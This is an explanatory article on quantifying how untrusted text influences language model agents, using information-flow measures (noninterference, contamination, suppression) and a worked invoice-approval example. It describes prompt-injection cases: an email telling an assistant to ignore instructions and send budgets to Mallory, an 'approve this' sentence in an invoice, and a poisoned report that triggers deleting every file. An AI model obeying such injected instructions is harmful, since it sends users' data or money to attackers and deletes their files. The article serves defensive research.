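# Measuring How Much Untrusted Input Influences a Language Model's Output

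## Why a yes-or-no test of influence is not enough

A language model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, decides what to do next, and does it by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request, such as "search the inbox for this word" or "send this message to that address", that ordinary software carries out. The result is added to the text the model reads. Some of that text comes from the user. Much of the rest is untrusted input, meaning content an attacker may have written or altered, such as emails, web pages, files, and the results of other tools. The model receives all of it as one stream, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from other content.

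Prompt injection is text in content a model reads that makes the model act on instructions its user did not give. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe a typical case. A user asks an assistant to read the emails about company budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send all the budgets to Mallory, and the assistant does so. Injected text can also have subtler effects. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), it can change which tool a model picks, what values it fills in, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

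But users often want untrusted text to influence the output, and the same document can contain both wanted and unwanted influence. *APEX* (2026) describes a case from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks under attack, in which the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The file contains a genuine increase of €100, followed by an attacker's instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment. An agent that lets nothing in the file affect its payments cannot do the task. The increase is a legitimate dependence, meaning influence from untrusted content that the user's task requires, while the change of recipient is an injection.

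### Integrity, taint tracking and noninterference

In computer security, this problem falls under integrity, the property that parties without authority cannot alter trusted results. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, knew of no widely accepted formal definition and started from the informal one, the prevention of unauthorised modification. Most of the formal work builds on Biba's model, which appears in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba observed that integrity is the counterpart of confidentiality, since confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that the two are not fully symmetric, because a program can also violate integrity on its own by computing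 the wrong answer.

Taint tracking puts Biba's view into practice by marking data as untrusted and passing the mark on to everything computed from it. Combined data is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. So in an example from Wu and colleagues, appending an external file of medical studies to a hospital's own clinical notes makes the whole combined file untrusted.

Untrusted data is easy to track when a program copies it, but it can also influence a result without being copied. Suppose y starts out false, and a program sets y to true if an untrusted variable x is true. The program never copies x into y, yet y ends up equal to x. This is an implicit flow. When x is false, the assignment never runs, so a tracker that follows only that run has nothing to mark. To avoid missing such flows, a tracker has to keep marking everything computed afterwards, and the marks eventually cover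 results that people need to use. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and judged that it made run-time labelling too restrictive for general use.

A language model seems close to the worst case for label creep, since anything in its context can affect any word it writes. After the model reads one untrusted email, a strict tracker marks all its later output. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, show this problem in FIDES, a label-based defence for agents. A rule that flags any path from a web page to a written report catches the attack they describe, but it would also flag ordinary research. Their auditing tool adds a check on meaning and a causal test, which replaces the suspect text with something neutral and checks whether the tool call would still happen. On 400 scenarios it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flows and false alarms) of 0.928, against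 0.522 for FIDES. They built the benchmark around the kinds of flow their tool targets, so the gap probably overstates its advantage. The tool also still outputs flagged paths, which a user has to judge harmful or harmless.

Noninterference is the condition behind all this marking. It holds when changing the untrusted input never changes the trusted output. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, write it for a program f that takes a tainted (untrusted) input and an untainted (trusted) one, and returns a tainted and an untainted output:

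for all a, a′: f(a, b) = (c, d) ⇒ f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

If the program runs twice with the same trusted input b and any two untrusted inputs a and a′, the tainted output may change from c to c′, but the trusted output d must stay the same.

Language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs can differ by luck alone. The standard fix, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, take as their starting point, is to compare probabilities: the two inputs must give every trusted result the same chance of occurring. Wu and colleagues apply this to the execution trace π, the sequence of steps a system takes to answer a query q. If two sets of information Q₁ and Q₂ agree on all their trusted content, then

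Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

The system meets the condition by splitting the work between a planner and an executor, with a monitor between them. The planner is a language model that writes the steps and sees only trusted data. The executor carries out the steps and can see any data. For the request "summarise test.doc", where the file is untrusted, the planner writes one step to fetch the file and another to summarise the result. If the planner requests the file's contents, the monitor blocks the request. A separate model instance then reads the file and writes the summary.

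So the file cannot change the plan, but it can still change every word of the summary. An attacker who plants a false claim in the file, or an instruction to leave something out, may well influence what the user reads. The definition permits this because it covers only the trace. If it were extended to the summary, the system would fail, because summaries of different files should differ. A summariser could pass only by writing the same thing about every file.

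Protecting only the plan works for tasks whose steps follow from the request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) draws attention to context-dependent tasks, where the agent has to read its surroundings before it can decide what to do. It argues that benchmarks without such tasks overrate defences that shut untrusted content out. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also warns that blocking the influence of untrusted content altogether can sacrifice fidelity to the task. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL, a defence that also keeps planning separate from untrusted reading, loses half its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks once its policy checks are on. They are presenting a rival system, but some loss of utility is unsurprising.

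Writing about ordinary programs, Li and colleagues had already called pure noninterference "usually too restrictive in practice". The usual remedy is endorsement, in which the program checks a piece of untrusted data, for instance by verifying a digital signature, and relabels it as trusted. But a signature on an email shows who sent it and is little help in predicting whether a model will obey a sentence in it. Endorsement is also all or nothing, since the relabelled text may go wherever trusted text goes. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, finds that noninterference is too restrictive for confidentiality as well, because an assistant that tells people when its user is free violates it by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, an imagined agent that does the same task with the same tools but never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

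Garby and colleagues describe prompt injection as a case where an earlier prompt has "unduly influenced" a response. Noninterference doesn't distinguish undue influence from any other influence.

### The invoice example

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes a task in which a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The approval step alone is enough to show the difficulty precisely. An assistant reads an invoice, compares the amount with its user's limit, and approves or rejects the payment. Approval is a privileged action, a tool call with consequences outside the conversation. The amount is over the limit half the time, and the invoice may also contain the sentence "approve this".

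Both the amount and the sentence are untrusted, since whoever sent the invoice wrote them. To keep them apart, it helps to borrow a device from *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which compares a document with a variant in which the attacker has inserted an instruction at one place and left all the original content alone. Here the honest amount stays fixed while the sentence comes and goes. Let r be the probability that the assistant obeys the sentence when the amount is over the limit, and assume that it makes no other mistakes. These are the probabilities of approval:

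| | Sentence absent | Sentence present |
|---|---|---|
| Amount within the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Amount over the limit | 0 | r |

An assistant with r = 0 ignores the sentence, and one with r = 1 always obeys it. A value in between may indicate a partial prompt injection. The attacker gains only in the bottom right cell, because an invoice within the limit would have gone through anyway.

If the invoice is untrusted input and the verdict is trusted output, noninterference fails at r = 1. It also fails at r = 0, because the amount changes the verdict, as it should. The test therefore gives the same result for an assistant that always obeys the injected sentence and one that is never affected by it. If only the sentence is declared untrusted, the condition holds exactly when r = 0, but this requires knowing beforehand which words are the attack. An assistant that obeys one time in a thousand also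 still gets the same result as one that always obeys.

The example is simplified, but *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar one to illustrate prompt injection. A model has to answer yes or no to whether an email is trying to sell something, and the email ends with an instruction to output "no".

### Influence in bits

To replace "yes" with an amount, most of the measures borrow from information theory. Four ideas are enough to begin with.

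A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the amount on the invoice, "over" and "within" each have probability ½.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the amount is equally likely to be within or over the limit, its entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = ½ + ½ = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If only one invoice in a hundred were over the limit, the entropy would drop to about 0.08 bits, because a guess of "within" would nearly always be right.

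The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If no invoice carries the sentence, someone who sees only the verdict can work out whether the amount was over the limit, so the mutual information between amount and verdict is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If every invoice carries the sentence and r = 1, the assistant approves everything, so no one can learn anything about the amount from the verdict, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

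A channel is any rule that fixes the distribution of the output for each input. The table above is a channel from invoices to verdicts. In the bottom row with r = 1, including the attacker's sentence always produces one verdict and omitting it always produces another. If the attacker includes it half the time, the verdict carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the attacker's choice. In the top row, both choices lead to approval, so the verdict carries 0 bits about the choice.

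### What a graded measure would have to do

Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that combines trusted and untrusted sensors, which may be acceptable if the untrusted ones cannot corrupt the result too much. They propose measuring contamination, the amount of information about untrusted input that appears in trusted output. Research on secrets takes a similar approach. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a branch of information-flow control that measures how much a system reveals instead of treating leakage as binary. For prompt injection, though, a numerical measure is useful only if it meets fairly demanding conditions.

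The measure has to separate the influence of the amount from that of the injected sentence. Let r = 1 and let half the invoices contain the sentence, regardless of amount. The assistant then rejects an invoice only when the amount is over the limit and the sentence is missing, which happens a quarter of the time. The verdict carries 0.81 bits about the invoice as a whole, compared with 1 bit when no invoice contains the sentence and 0 bits when every invoice does. Total influence therefore falls as the attack spreads, so anyone monitoring that total for signs of trouble would be wrongly reassured.

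A measure of influence also has to hold up against an attacker who adapts. Chen and colleagues trained models to ignore instructions in the data portion of a query, and every hand-written attack they tried then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Against the same defence on a Llama model, an attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective strings succeeded 58% of the time. Each figure depends on the attack as much as on the defence. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences. Averages can also mislead. If one over-limit invoice in a thousand has the sentence and r = 1, the verdict carries only about 0.01 bits about whether the sentence is there, yet the attacker gets every one of those invoices paid and can send more.

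It must be possible to estimate the number from a real model. A hundred runs on one over-limit invoice containing the sentence are enough to estimate r with a standard error of at most five percentage points. A summary is harder to measure because a hundred runs may well produce a hundred different texts, and counting them gives almost no information about the underlying distribution. Logs are of limited help because, as Cai and colleagues note, untrusted text that acts as a condition, such as "if the email mentions 'urgent', use this tool", can redirect an agent without leaving any of its content in the tool call.

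Finally, the number has to add up sensibly over many steps, because an agent's trajectory (the sequence of readings, model outputs and tool calls it makes during one task) can be long. Simple addition can overstate the total. In a program that Clarkson and Schneider analyse, one run reveals the last bit of an untrusted input and the next reveals the last two, so the runs reveal two bits in total, but adding them gives three. Small leaks can also accumulate. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw in CaMeL through which each run leaks one bit (whether the security policy blocked the attempt), and a program that keeps retrying can extract an entire secret. Influence may also appear only at a later step. In one of the attacks that Wu and colleagues demonstrate, an agent reads a poisoned report and emails it to a colleague as asked, and measuring influence at either step would show nothing wrong.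 The third step is to delete the report, but the injected instruction makes the agent delete every file in the directory.

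## Contamination: how much untrusted information reaches the output

Clarkson and Schneider introduced contamination in 2010 as a graded form of taint tracking. In their model, a user writes a program's trusted inputs and reads its trusted outputs, while an attacker writes its untrusted inputs. They measure contamination by how much the user could learn about the untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs. For a language model agent, the user would be the person making the request, the attacker would be whoever wrote an email the agent reads, and the trusted output would be the agent's reply or tool call. In their model, the user cannot read the email directly, because the measure would then mostly count what the user learned by reading it.

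Contamination includes any untrusted information the user learns from the output, even if the user could easily ignore it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs the pair (t, u), where t is the trusted input and u is the untrusted input. All of u counts as contamination, because in taint tracking a contaminant does damage just by being present. By this standard, an assistant that answers correctly and then quotes a suspicious email in a clearly marked box has at least as much contamination as one that mixes the email's claims into its answer. The definition also assumes a user who reasons perfectly and knows how the program works, so if an assistant's choice of words varies slightly with the content of the email, that adds to contamination even if no real person would notice.

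### One run and the average run

For a single run with trusted input t, untrusted input u and trusted output o, contamination is

C₁ = I(u, o | t) = log₂ [ Pr(u, o | t) / ( Pr(u | t) · Pr(o | t) ) ]

This equals log₂ [ Pr(o | u, t) / Pr(o | t) ], which is easier to interpret. The numerator is the probability of this output given what the attacker actually wrote. The denominator is the probability of the same output averaged over everything the attacker might have written. If the two are equal, the output gives no information about the attacker's choice and C₁ is 0.

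Clarkson and Schneider use the example of a program that sets o to u xor t, where all three are single bits and xor gives 1 when its two inputs differ. A fair coin flip sets each input. Suppose t = 1 and u = 0, so o = 1. Given t = 1, the probability that u = 0 is ½, and so is the probability that o = 1. The probability of both is also ½, because each implies the other. So C₁ = log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Every other possible combination also gives 1 bit.

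The expected form is the average of C₁ over all runs:

C = I(U; O | T)

The capital letters stand for whole distributions. Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a monitor could use the single-run form to limit contamination while a program runs, and that analyzing the program beforehand could bound the average.

Both forms condition on the trusted input, which the user already knows. Leaving it out can make the number too low or too high. In the xor program, someone who sees only o learns nothing about u, because o is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever bit the attacker chose, so I(U; O) = 0. Someone who also sees t can recover u exactly. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh give an example of the opposite error in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*. The program copies the trusted input to the output, and the untrusted input happens to be identical to the trusted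 input. The output therefore matches the attacker's input, and I(U; O) is as large as it can be, although the attacker had no effect on the output. Conditioning on t corrects this, because t already reveals u and I(U; O | T) is therefore 0.

The conditional form is harder to calculate, because many existing tools handle only ordinary mutual information. Chothia and colleagues relate the two (their theorem has a plus sign here, but their derivation gives a minus):

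I(U; O | T) = I(U; T, O) − I(U; T)

If the attacker's input is independent of the trusted input, the last term is 0 and an ordinary tool is enough. But an attacker who knows a company's approval limit can tailor an invoice to it, and the ordinary tool then overstates contamination.

### The same formula for secrets

Biba's duality between integrity and confidentiality extends to these quantities. Researchers who study secrets had already defined leakage as I(S; P_out | P_in), the information that public outputs reveal about secret inputs to someone who knows the public inputs. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives the definition of contamination. If u in the xor program is a secret bit and t and o are public, the program leaks 1 bit, by the same calculation as before. Clarkson and Schneider again present contamination as the dual of leakage in the 2014 journal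 version.

The correspondence is looser in practice. Someone trying to discover a secret doesn't know it yet, so their public inputs can't depend on it, and the shortcut above is always valid for leakage. But as Chothia and colleagues point out, trusted data often isn't secret, and an attack on integrity may rely on knowing it. They also treat outputs differently in the two cases. An eavesdropper sees a series of values without knowing which variables they came from, whereas a user of trusted outputs should know.

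Another difference between leakage and contamination matters more for language models. Leakage harms the victim because an adversary learns the secret, whereas contamination gives information to the user, who may have asked the assistant what an email contains. The same formula measures both, but the reason for wanting a small value applies only partly to contamination.

### Calculating contamination for a program

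Clarkson and Schneider defined contamination without saying how to compute it for real programs. Chothia and colleagues built a tool that computes it for programs written in a small programming language. The programmer gives each input a probability distribution and tags variables as trusted inputs, untrusted inputs or trusted outputs. The tool then builds a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Each state contains the commands still to run, the current values of the variables, and the tagged values so far. The path splits whenever the program makes a random choice, and the tool multiplies the probabilities along each branch. The final states give Pr(t, u, o) for every combination, and contamination can be calculated from these probabilities alone. The xor program has four combinations, each with probability ¼, and its contamination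 is 1 bit.

One of their examples is a program that broadcasts four cells, each containing 0 or 1, where an error adds 1 to each cell with probability p. The cells are trusted and the errors untrusted. Contamination is by definition four times the entropy of one error, so it rises to 4 bits at p = ½, then falls to about 0.3 bits at p = 0.99 and 0 at p = 1. At p = 1 every cell is wrong, but the output tells the user nothing new about the errors because they were certain to occur.

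Chothia and colleagues' model of Libor is closer to the problem of prompt injection. Libor estimated the rate at which London banks lent to each other by averaging the banks' own estimates, and some banks reported false figures to move it. In the model, four banks estimate a true rate between 1 and 4, and one corrupt bank tries to push the result up or down. Contamination is 0 if the corrupt bank does nothing, 0.22 bits if it shifts its estimate by one point, and 0.79 bits out of a possible 1 if it always reports the highest or lowest rate. These figures seem to rank the strategies sensibly. The untrusted input is only the direction of the push. The corrupt bank's honest estimate also affects Libor, but they treat it as ordinary noise in the program. They could separate the two because they wrote both parts of the bank's behaviour, whereas an email doesn't come with its honest and manipulative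 parts already separated.

The method is infeasible for free text. The tool handles a typical program with 2¹² states (about 4,000) in seconds and one with 2²² (about 4 million) overnight. A language model that chooses from 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 2.5 billion possible two-token replies, even without counting the different emails it could be replying to.

The denominator, Pr(o | t), is mostly what makes the fraction hard to calculate. If a model exposes its token probabilities, Pr(o | u, t) is easy to calculate. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the reply, given the request, the email and the tokens before it. Pr(o | t) is the average of Pr(o | u, t) over every email the attacker could have sent, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody can list all those emails. A few thousand sample emails would give an estimate, but a reply to one email is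 usually extremely unlikely as a reply to any other, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether the sample included a similar email.

Even an exact figure might not be much use for a summary. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely emails and a summariser writes a different summary for each. Contamination is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, the maximum. It would also be 10 bits if each email contained an instruction to write a different false summary and the summariser obeyed every time.

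### Contamination in the invoice example

The invoice assistant has only two possible outputs, so its contamination is easy to calculate by hand. The trusted input is the user's request and limit, which stay the same, and the whole invoice is untrusted. Half the amounts are over the limit. Let q be the share of invoices that contain "approve this", regardless of amount, and let r again be the probability that the assistant obeys the sentence when the amount is over the limit.

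The assistant rejects an invoice with probability ½(1 − qr). Write h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p. The uncertainty about the verdict is then h(½(1 − qr)), but (q/2)·h(r) of this comes from the assistant's own randomness and reveals nothing about the invoice. Subtracting it gives

C = h(½(1 − qr)) − (q/2)·h(r)

The results in bits are:

| Share of invoices with the sentence | Never obeys (r = 0) | Obeys half the time (r = ½) | Always obeys (r = 1) |
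|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| All | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The honest reader has 1 bit of contamination in every row, while the assistant that always obeys has less in every row where the sentence appears. Choosing the assistant with lower contamination would therefore mean choosing the hijacked one. When half the invoices contain the sentence, the assistant that obeys half the time has lower contamination than either of the others, because its random behaviour makes the verdict less informative about the invoice. Contamination doesn't consistently rise or fall as obedience increases, so it is a poor measure of partial injection.

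For the assistant that always obeys, about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits are information about the amount, and the other 0.5 are information about the sentence given the amount. The honest reader's output carries 1 bit about the amount and 0 bits about the sentence given the amount. The attack has replaced information the user wanted with information about the attacker's choice, which the total alone doesn't show.

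The single-run form has the same problem. If the sentence is on half the invoices, the assistant that always obeys it approves three quarters of them. Each approval therefore has log₂ (1 ÷ ¾) = 0.42 bits of contamination, whether the assistant approved the invoice because the amount was within the limit or because of the sentence. Each rejection has log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits, even though every rejection is correct. A monitor that blocked any run above 1 bit would block all the correct rejections and let every fraudulent payment through.

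Treating only the sentence as untrusted, just as the Libor model treats only the push as untrusted, ranks the assistants correctly, at least when half the invoices contain the sentence. Contamination is then 0 for the assistant that never obeys, 0.16 bits for the one that obeys half the time and 0.5 bits for the one that always obeys. But if every invoice contains the sentence, contamination is 0 for all three, because the sentence's presence is already certain and the user can't learn anything more about it from the verdict.

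This second problem would remain even if someone could label every attack perfectly. Contamination depends on q, which nobody knows and which the attacker can change at any time. Contamination also depends on the ordinary invoices. If over-limit amounts became rare, the honest reader's contamination would fall without any change in the assistant. Taking the worst case over all input distributions avoids having to guess the distribution, and gives channel capacity.

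### When the user is wrong about the attacker

Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination for a user whose assumptions about the attacker may be false. The idea comes from research on secrets. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider describe someone guessing a password that is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has said it is A, so the guesser gives A a probability of 98% and B and C 1% each. The password is actually C, so the guesser tries A, fails, and now considers B and C equally likely.

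The guesser has clearly learned something but is less certain than before. The entropy of the belief has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on reduced uncertainty registers no flow of information. Clarkson and colleagues instead measure a belief's inaccuracy, defined as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the truth. Here the inaccuracy falls from 6.64 bits to 1 bit, so the failed guess conveyed 5.64 bits.

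For contamination, let B be the user's belief about the untrusted input before the run, and let B′ be the same belief after the user has seen t and o and updated by Bayes' rule. If the attacker's actual input was u, then

C_B = log₂ [ B′(u) / B(u) ]

Clarkson and Schneider prove that this measure equals C₁ when B supplies the probabilities in C₁. Its average equals C when the user's belief is correct, meaning that the attacker draws inputs from B. The measure also applies when the user's belief is wrong.

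This fixes one of the failures in the invoice example. Suppose every invoice contains the sentence and the assistant always obeys it, but the user, who knows how the assistant behaves, believes that only one invoice in a hundred contains the sentence. The user expects approval with probability 0.505, so each approval has log₂ (1 ÷ 0.505) = 0.99 bits of contamination. The expected form gave 0 because the attacker was consistent. We also don't need to know how often real attackers use the sentence to calculate the figure for a run, although someone still has to specify what the user believes.

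The belief-based version doesn't help with the ranking, because an honest approval of an invoice within the limit also has 0.99 bits under the same belief. When the amount is really over the limit, the approval badly misleads the user by lowering their probability of "over the limit" from ½ to 1 in 101. Measured on the amount alone, their belief becomes 5.66 bits less accurate.

Clarkson and colleagues use their metric to analyze this kind of misinformation and show that deterministic programs cannot produce it. The assistant that always obeys is deterministic once the whole invoice is fixed, so its total contamination can't be negative, and the harm appears only when the amount is measured separately. If a model samples its output, even its total contamination can be negative. Suppose half the invoices contain the sentence, the user knows this, and the assistant obeys half the time. A fraudulent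 approval then lowers the user's probability for the true invoice from ¼ to ⅕, which is a contamination of −0.32 bits, the lowest of any outcome.

The formula breaks down if a user has never considered injection, because B(u) is then 0 and the initial inaccuracy is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues suggest allowing only beliefs that give every possibility some minimum probability. This is easy with four kinds of invoice, but for emails it would mean assigning a probability to every piece of text an attacker might write, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

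## Suppression: how much of the correct output is lost

If every invoice contains "approve this" and an assistant always obeys, its contamination is 0, even though its verdicts no longer show which invoices are over the limit. Clarkson and Schneider have a second measure for this kind of damage, suppression, which is the amount of information about the correct output that the actual output fails to convey. Suppression comes from the idea of program correctness, and contamination comes from taint tracking.

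The simplest form is channel suppression, for programs that should pass on their trusted input unchanged. A sender supplies the trusted input, and a receiver reads the trusted output and tries to work out what the sender sent. An attacker interferes by choosing the untrusted input, which the receiver can't see. If T_in is the trusted input and T_out is the trusted output, channel suppression is

CS = H(T_in | T_out)

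Suppression is the receiver's average uncertainty about the input after reading the output. For a single run, it is −log₂ of the probability that the receiver then assigns to the true input. Chothia and colleagues point out that the average equals H(T_in) − I(T_in; T_out), so existing tools can do most of the calculation.

Contamination and suppression can occur separately or together. Clarkson and Schneider show this with three small programs, each of which should output the trusted input t. In the table, u is the attacker's input and n is noise from the program itself. Each of t, u and n is a fair coin flip.

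| Program | Contamination (bits) | Suppression (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| o := (t, u) | 1 | 0 |
| o := t xor n | 0 | 1 |
| o := t xor u | 1 | 1 |

The pair (t, u) contains everything the receiver wants, plus the attacker's input. The noisy program has no untrusted input, so it has no contamination, but its output is useless. The last program's one-bit output has one bit of contamination and one bit of suppression. Both are possible because the two measures are defined for different readers. The user in the contamination model supplied t and can therefore recover u from the output, while the receiver in the suppression model doesn't know t and can't recover t or u.

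### The attacker's share

The second and third programs each lose one bit, but only the third loses it to an attacker. To separate the causes, Clarkson and Schneider define the program's own share as H(T_in | T_out, U_in), the uncertainty that would remain if the receiver also knew the attacker's input U_in. The attacker's share is

CS_A = max CS − min CS

where the maximum and minimum are over all the ways the attacker could choose the untrusted input. In one of their examples, a program combines a two-bit message with two bits from the attacker and one random bit of its own. The random bit costs the receiver 1 bit whatever the attacker does. An attacker who always sends 00 adds nothing to this, while one who sends random bits destroys the whole message. The attacker's share is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

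An honest process may also lose much of the information in the correct output. In the Libor model of Chothia and colleagues, the true rate has 2 bits of entropy, and the published rate loses 0.49 of them even if every bank is honest, because the banks' estimates are noisy. The loss rises to 0.69 bits if the corrupt bank shifts its estimate by one point, and to 1.08 bits if it always reports the highest or lowest rate. The manipulation itself therefore accounts for only 0.20 or 0.60 bits, so treating the total loss as the effect of an attack would overstate that effect.

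### Comparing a program with its specification

Most programs are supposed to do more than copy their input. Program suppression therefore compares an implementation with a specification, an ideal program that always gives the correct output and that the attacker can't influence. Both run on the same trusted input. If T_spec is the correct output and T_impl is the actual one, program suppression is

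PS = H(T_spec | T_impl)

The information that does get through, I(T_spec; T_impl), is called program transmission.

Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a program that should add up the elements of an array. Suppose the array has ten elements, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One faulty version skips the first element and loses exactly 1 bit, the entropy of that element. Another reads one cell too many, where the attacker has put a random 0 or 1, and loses about 0.93 bits. The loss is slightly below 1 bit because extreme totals reveal information about the attacker's value. For example, a total of 0 is possible only if that value is 0.

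Unlike contamination, suppression has no counterpart for secrets. Replacing "trusted" with "public" in its definition gives the amount of information about the correct public output that a program's actual public output fails to convey, which doesn't indicate whether the program keeps its secrets. A program that prints random digits instead of the right answer has high suppression but leaks nothing, and one that prints a password instead may have equally high suppression while leaking the whole password.

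Suppression can still help protect secrets. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when a program releases part of a secret, leakage and channel suppression add up to the information in the secret. For example, a birth date within a known year contains about 8.5 bits of information. Publishing only the month leaks 3.6 bits and suppresses the other 4.9.

### Suppression in the invoice example

For the invoice assistant, the correct output is "reject" if the amount is over the limit and "approve" otherwise. In the original definition of suppression, the specification is deterministic and reads only trusted input. The only trusted inputs here are the user's request and limit, which never change, so such a specification would give the same verdict on every invoice. Suppression would then be 0 for every assistant, because a constant verdict has no uncertainty. The calculation below therefore extends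 the definition by letting the specification also read the amount, which is untrusted.

Half the amounts are again over the limit, and q and r have the same meaning as before. Rejections are always correct, so they leave no uncertainty. The assistant approves with probability ½(1 + qr), and a fraction qr/(1 + qr) of those approvals should have been rejections. This gives

PS = ½(1 + qr) · h(qr/(1 + qr))

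The results in bits are:

| Share of invoices with the sentence | Never obeys (r = 0) | Obeys half the time (r = ½) | Always obeys (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| All | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

The honest reader loses none of the correct output in any row. Wherever the sentence appears, more obedient readers lose more. In the same comparison, the honest reader ranked last on contamination.

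Suppression also ranks single runs sensibly. If half the invoices contain the sentence and the assistant always obeys it, suppression is 0 bits for a correct rejection, 0.58 for a correct approval, and 1.58 for a fraudulent approval. However, a monitor can't use these figures to stop payments, because calculating them requires the correct verdict, and the assistant wouldn't be needed if that verdict were already available.

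The table gives 0.69 bits both for an assistant that always obeys the sentence when it is on half the invoices and for one that obeys half the time when it is on all of them. The attacker's share distinguishes these two assistants. The attacker does the most damage by putting the sentence on every invoice and the least by leaving it out, so the shares are the values in the bottom row, which are 0, 0.69 and 1 bit. Finding them doesn't require an estimate of how often real attackers use the sentence.

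The attacker's share can also help evaluate a defence. Clarkson and Schneider show that sending each bit three times and taking the majority reduces suppression if each copy is more likely than not to arrive intact. Suppose an assistant reads each invoice in three independent runs and takes the majority verdict. If r = 0.1, the majority verdict follows the sentence 2.8% of the time, and the attacker's share falls from 0.24 bits to 0.09. If r = 0.9, it follows the sentence 97.2% of the time, and the share rises slightly, from 0.95 bits to 0.99.

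However, the attacker's share also depends on the mix of invoice amounts. If one invoice in a hundred is over the limit, an assistant that approves everything loses only 0.08 bits, even though it approves every fraudulent invoice.

### An assistant that reverses every verdict

Suppose the injected sentence is instead "give the opposite verdict", every invoice contains it, and the assistant always obeys. The assistant then pays every invoice over the limit and rejects all the others. Its suppression is 0, because anyone who knows the verdicts are reversed can recover the correct ones.

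This follows from how Clarkson and Schneider chose to define suppression. They allow an implementation to output the right bits in reverse order, or combined with a known constant, because a knowledgeable user could undo the change. Chothia and colleagues note that the measure requires an implementation to preserve the information but not to produce the same result. In their four-cell broadcast program, suppression is 0 when an error is certain to add 1 to every cell. If the program then changes every 2 to a 1 to repair the damage, about half the cells become correct, but suppression rises to its maximum of 4 bits because all four cells now contain 1.

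A person reading a report might be able to correct for a known reversal, but payment software carries out an invoice approval as given. For privileged actions like this, it matters whether the verdict itself is right, because reconstructing the right verdict afterwards helps little.

The attacker's share does detect this particular hijacking. If the attacker put the reversing sentence on a random half of the invoices, nobody could tell which verdicts to reverse, and the full bit would be lost. The share is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Another remedy is the belief-based version of suppression, which Clarkson and Schneider define as the inaccuracy that remains in the receiver's belief about the correct output. When a verdict is reversed, a user who doesn't know about the reversal and believes the assistant is right 99% of the time gives the correct verdict a probability of 1%. Each reversed verdict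 has 6.64 bits of suppression, while each unreversed one has about 0.01. Suppression in this version grows with the user's misplaced trust, which seems right, but it depends on the user as much as on the assistant.

The measure can also exaggerate small errors. Chothia and colleagues consider a program that should average eight numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, but averages only some of them to save effort. Leaving out one number changes the average by at most 0.375 but loses 2 of the roughly 3.7 bits in the exact answer, because the missing number could have been any of the four values. An assistant that rounds a budget total could therefore have more suppression than one that reverses every approval.

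### Who decides what the correct output is

It was easy to decide that the specification should use the amount, because the amount is clearly a legitimate part of an invoice. For the landlord's notice in AgentDojo, the specification would have to use the rent increase and ignore the new recipient. Someone has to decide which parts of the input to use for every task before they can calculate suppression. The specification also treats those parts as true. If a fraudster sends an invoice for work nobody did and keeps the amount under the limit, the correct output under the specification is still "approve", so approving the invoice doesn't count as suppression.

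Many tasks also have more than one correct output. Clarkson and Schneider require a deterministic specification and leave nondeterministic ones for future work. Chothia and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that should roll a fair die. A perfect implementation also rolls a fair die, but its result is independent of the specification's, so it loses all 2.58 bits, the same as a heavily biased die would. Similarly, if an email has 64 equally good summaries and the specification picks one at random, an assistant that independently picks a good summary loses 6 bits.

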